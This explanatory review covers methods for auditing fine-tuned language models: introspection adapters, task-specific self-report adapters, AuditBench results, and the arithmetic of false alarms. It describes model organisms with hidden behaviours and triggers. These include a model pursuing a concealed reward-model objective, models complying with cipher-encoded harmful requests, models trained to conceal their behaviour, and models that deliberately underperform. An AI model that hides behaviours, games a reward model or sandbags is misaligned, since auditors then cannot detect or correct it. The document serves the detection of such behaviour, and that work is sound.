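Goel and colleagues introduced the idea of training an adapter to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. With the adapter, a model could name its hidden topic but not the trigger for it. They also fine-tuned models on sets of 100 news stories, each set based on a single headline that never appeared in the stories, and trained another adapter to recover the headlines. With a small Qwen3 model, the answers scored 4.22 out of 5.

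Neither adapter worked on the other's type of model. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on models trained on news stories, compared with 1.00 for asking them without an adapter. The headline adapter scored 1.22 on models with hidden topics, compared with 1.21 without an adapter.

A commenter on the forum post by Goel and colleagues suggested that the topic adapter imitates the trigger and then makes the model name whatever comes to mind. All the triggers in its training were number codes, so one imitation could have worked for every model. But the adapter scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character it had not seen in training. If it works by imitation, it must imitate something more general than a number code.

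Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to many kinds of behavior and called the result an introspection adapter. They built it as follows:

1. They fine-tuned 682 copies of one model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, to show known behaviors in eight categories. One copy downplayed fire risks, for example, and another mentioned tidal pools whatever the subject.
2. For each copy, they wrote answers in the first person that correctly described its behavior, and paired them with questions such as whether it did anything unusual.
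3. They trained a single shared adapter on many copies at once, so that each copy would give its own description.
4. They attached the adapter to copies they had held back, had another model score the resulting descriptions, and trained the adapter further to favor accurate ones.
5. They attached the finished adapter to models with other behaviors and asked the same kinds of question.

Most of their tests used an adapter trained on six of the eight categories. The aim of the third step is

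$$\min_{A} \; -\sum_{i} \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)$$

where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta_i$ is the adapter that gives copy $i$ its behavior, $A$ is the shared adapter, $x$ is a question and $y$ is a correct description. The symbol $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. Training changes only $A$, which is the same for every copy, and the questions do not name the behavior. To give different copies different correct descriptions, the combined model has to use something in $\Delta_i$.

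The adapter works only on models fine-tuned from the same original model. Building it takes a lot of resources, but auditors can then apply it to any number of those models with little extra effort.

### What models reported with the adapter

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned their behaviors differently from the 682 copies. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their hidden behavior correctly at least some of the time. This standard is easy to meet because each model answered many questions. A model that guessed correctly only 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

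In a stricter test, an AI agent examined each model 16 times and ended each examination with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The current version of *AuditBench* gives 58.0% for the best tool it tested and 35.5% for ordinary conversation alone. The adapter is therefore clearly better than just talking to the model, but its lead over the best alternative may be very small.

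Another model had 52 behaviors that all served a hidden objective of getting high scores from a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model reported two of these behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 was a behavior its trainers had not taught it directly.

The model never stated the objective itself. The shared adapter had trained on copies of the model that each had one behavior to report, so it had little practice finding a purpose behind dozens of behaviors. The model may also have learned the separate behaviors without representing their common purpose in a form it could report.

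Nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher gave similarly incomplete reports. A second AI system read the answers these models gave with the adapter and recognized at least once, for seven of the nine, that the model complied with harmful requests. None of the nine mentioned the cipher.

Shenoy and colleagues also trained adapters for Qwen3 models of three sizes and tested them on behaviors left out of the training. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in the model with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size, so someone who only questioned the models directly would have concluded that size made no difference. The larger models may hold more usable information about their behavior, or adapter training may work better in larger models.

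The adapter was less effective for behaviors already present in the original model. In tests of two AuditBench behaviors, models correctly reported the behavior in 22% to 26% of answers when the researchers added it after training the adapter, but in 8% to 10% when the original model already had it. This matters to a developer who wants to question the original model about itself.

### Whether the adapter reveals knowledge or decodes it

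Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter draws out an ability models already have rather than teaching them a new one. Their best evidence comes from replacing the adapter with a single fixed vector in one layer, like the constant vectors that changed models' choices and reports together. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the vector raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the unaided rate. The vector is the same for every model and every word, so it has little room to store translations for hundreds of behaviors.

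However, the unaided rate was low. If it was below 10%, as it was in the comparison of sizes, the vector raised it to less than 24%. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer, which can vary the strength of its effect from word to word, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

Shenoy and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to attach a safety warning to every sentence. They calculated which words each layer would favor if the computation stopped there. Words about hazards and protective gear appeared in some layers but faded before the last ones. When a small adapter was attached, these words persisted to the end and the model could describe its habit. This would be expected if the model already had the knowledge but could not state it, although the analysis covers only one behavior.

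The main reason to doubt the claim is that the adapter also makes models report behaviors they do not have. Shenoy and colleagues attached it to models without the behaviors in its training set, including the original Llama model, and these models often claimed to have them. This could happen even if the adapter draws on real knowledge, because every copy in its training had something to report. The adapter may therefore never have learned to answer that nothing is unusual.

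The choice of training copies also affected the reports. On one group of AuditBench models, an adapter trained without harmless roles, such as a safety-minded medical expert, produced correct reports 40.5% of the time, while adapters trained with such roles averaged 25.6%. The audited models were the same, so the difference must have come from the adapters. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that training on so many harmless roles made harmful descriptions less likely.

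The adapters also did much better on the kinds of behavior they were trained on. Adapters for the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, trained on seven categories of behavior, correctly reported new behaviors from those categories 64.4% of the time, but were correct only about 10% of the time for AuditBench models. The AuditBench models had learned to conceal their behavior, which accounts for some of the gap. But the gap also fits the idea that the adapter is a decoder that has learned to translate certain traces of fine-tuning into words.

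A decoder can be separate from the model it describes. *LoRAcles* presents language models that read the weights of another model's adapter and answer questions about them. They achieved the best results on AuditBench at the time and could sometimes describe triggers defined by meaning. This is not self-report, but it gives an auditor the same kind of information.

Decoders, which are models used to describe another model's internal activity, can also fill gaps with information from their own training. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested several decoding methods. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model trained as a decoder was right 64% of the time, and an ordinary copy that was given only the original text did equally well. When the decoder and the model it described had learned different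 facts, the decoder often answered with the facts it had learned itself.

An introspection adapter cannot succeed just by reading the question, because the question does not contain the answer. But its false reports closely resemble those that Li and colleagues found. When the adapter detects no clear sign of a behavior, the model may instead report one from the adapter's training.

Both sides can agree that the fine-tuned model contains the information, because an adapter identical for every model could not otherwise distinguish between them. They disagree about whether a route from that information to words existed before the adapter was trained. The single vector suggests that it largely did for some behaviors. Researchers could test this further by training a second adapter on swapped descriptions, so that models that downplay fire risks say they mention tidal pools. If this adapter learned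 as quickly as one trained on true descriptions, training probably creates the route.

### Reports built from one model's own training

An adapter trained on other models may fail on one that is unlike them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, a paper from July, therefore build a separate adapter for each model they audit, using the data that its developers fine-tuned it on. They run the model on up to 500 prompts $P_i$ from that data and on equally many neutral prompts $N_i$. They record the activations $h$ just before each answer begins and average the differences:

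$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ h(P_i) - h(N_i) \right]$$

The vector $v$ represents what the model learned to do. The adapter is then trained on general questions about unusual behavior, with a penalty for activations that do not point at least partly in the direction of $v$. This penalty is meant to keep the representation of the learned behavior active while the model describes itself. Another penalty discourages the model from performing the behavior. Without it, a model that had learned to answer in French might answer questions about itself in French without mentioning the habit.

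The adapter's training questions and answers never mention the behavior, so the adapter, unlike an introspection adapter, learns no list of behaviors that the model could draw on. When Kutsyk and Zieliński replaced $v$ with a random direction, the correct reports disappeared, so they depended on $v$ itself.

They tested both methods on eight fine-tuned versions of the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. Seven had hidden behaviors, and the eighth had trained only on ordinary instructions and had nothing to hide. Each model gave five answers to each of 100 questions, and a question counted as a success if at least one of the five was correct:

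| Measure | Task-specific adapter | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over the eight models | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Models with a success rate below 0.10 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of all answers that described a wrong behavior | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Success rate for the model with nothing to hide | 0.72 | 0.36 |

For the model with no hidden quirk, the correct answer was that it gives unusually thorough replies. Without an adapter, it gave this answer on 55% of the questions. The introspection adapter made it less accurate, mostly by causing it to report quirks it did not have.

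The introspection adapter's success rate varied widely, even between similar behaviors. It succeeded on every question for a model that worked French phrases into English replies, but on none for a model that switched to French entirely. When Kutsyk and Zieliński used the same data but different fine-tuning settings to train another model to use French phrases, the success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The task-specific method stayed between 0.61 and 0.81 across the settings they tried. Since the behavior was meant to be the same each time, the drop supports the view that the introspection adapter decodes particular traces of training.

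The comparison probably understates what introspection adapters can do, because Shenoy and colleagues got their main results with a model five times larger. Other raters also found that the introspection adapter produced only 1.3 to 1.7 times as many wrong reports as the task-specific one, while the automated judge's ratings in the table show about twice as many.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested whether the task-specific adapter merely summarizes the training data. They built adapters for five checkpoints of the model that learned to switch to French after a trigger, and measured how much more French each checkpoint used with the trigger than without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. While this score was 0.26 or lower, the success rate was at most 0.08. Once the score reached 0.70, the success rate rose above 0.50. The training data was the same throughout, so the reports depended on what the model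 had learned from it. At the first checkpoint, the score was 0.00, so the model evidently had not yet learned to make the switch.

The reports could also describe behavior beyond the training examples. One model was trained only on false answers to trivia questions but came to give false answers more generally. With its task-specific adapter, 420 of its 500 reports described a general tendency to answer falsely, according to the automated judge, while the introspection adapter produced no such reports. But the judge overcounted. Other raters checked a sample of the reports it had labeled general and agreed in only about 30% of cases.

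The two methods suit different auditors. A developer who has the training data can build a task-specific adapter for an important model before releasing it. An outside auditor who has the model but not the data could use an introspection adapter, if someone has built one for the same original model. Neither method reliably identifies triggers. Even when models described their behavior correctly, they often invented the condition for it, such as the user greeting them in Spanish.

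### How many false alarms an auditor could accept

AuditBench success rates do not measure how often an adapter would raise a false alarm about a harmless model, because every model in the set has a hidden behavior and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses out of ten and still succeed. Shenoy and colleagues likewise point out that their rate of correct reports reflects only true positives.

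Shenoy and colleagues did compare true and false claims of one kind, using two models that other researchers had trained to underperform deliberately on some tasks. When these models had an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of their answers included a claim of some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which had other hidden behaviors. The details in the two underperforming models' claims were usually wrong. Shenoy and colleagues warn that some other feature of the two models' training could explain the difference, and they had no harmless models for comparison.

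Suppose these rates hold in general, and that 20 of 1,000 fine-tuned models deliberately underperform. An auditor asks each model one question with the adapter attached and treats any claim of underperformance as an alarm. About 7 of the 20 raise an alarm, and so do about 155 of the other 980. The probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.33}{0.02 \times 0.33 + 0.98 \times 0.158} \approx 0.04$$

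Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the next step is a test of the model's abilities that takes little effort, the auditor will find one underperforming model for about every 25 they test, compared with one in 50 if they pick models at random. If an alarm blocks a model's release, the auditor will wrongly block about 155 models. For at least half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.7%.

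Asking each model more questions may not help much, because a model that makes a false claim once may repeat it for the same reason. An auditor would do better to measure how often harmless models make such claims and investigate only the models that make them more often. The auditor could then test the claimed behavior directly.

An auditor also learns little when a model does not claim to be underperforming. About 13 of the 20 underperforming models make no such claim. A model that does not make the claim still has a 1.6% chance of underperforming, compared with 2% before the auditor asked.
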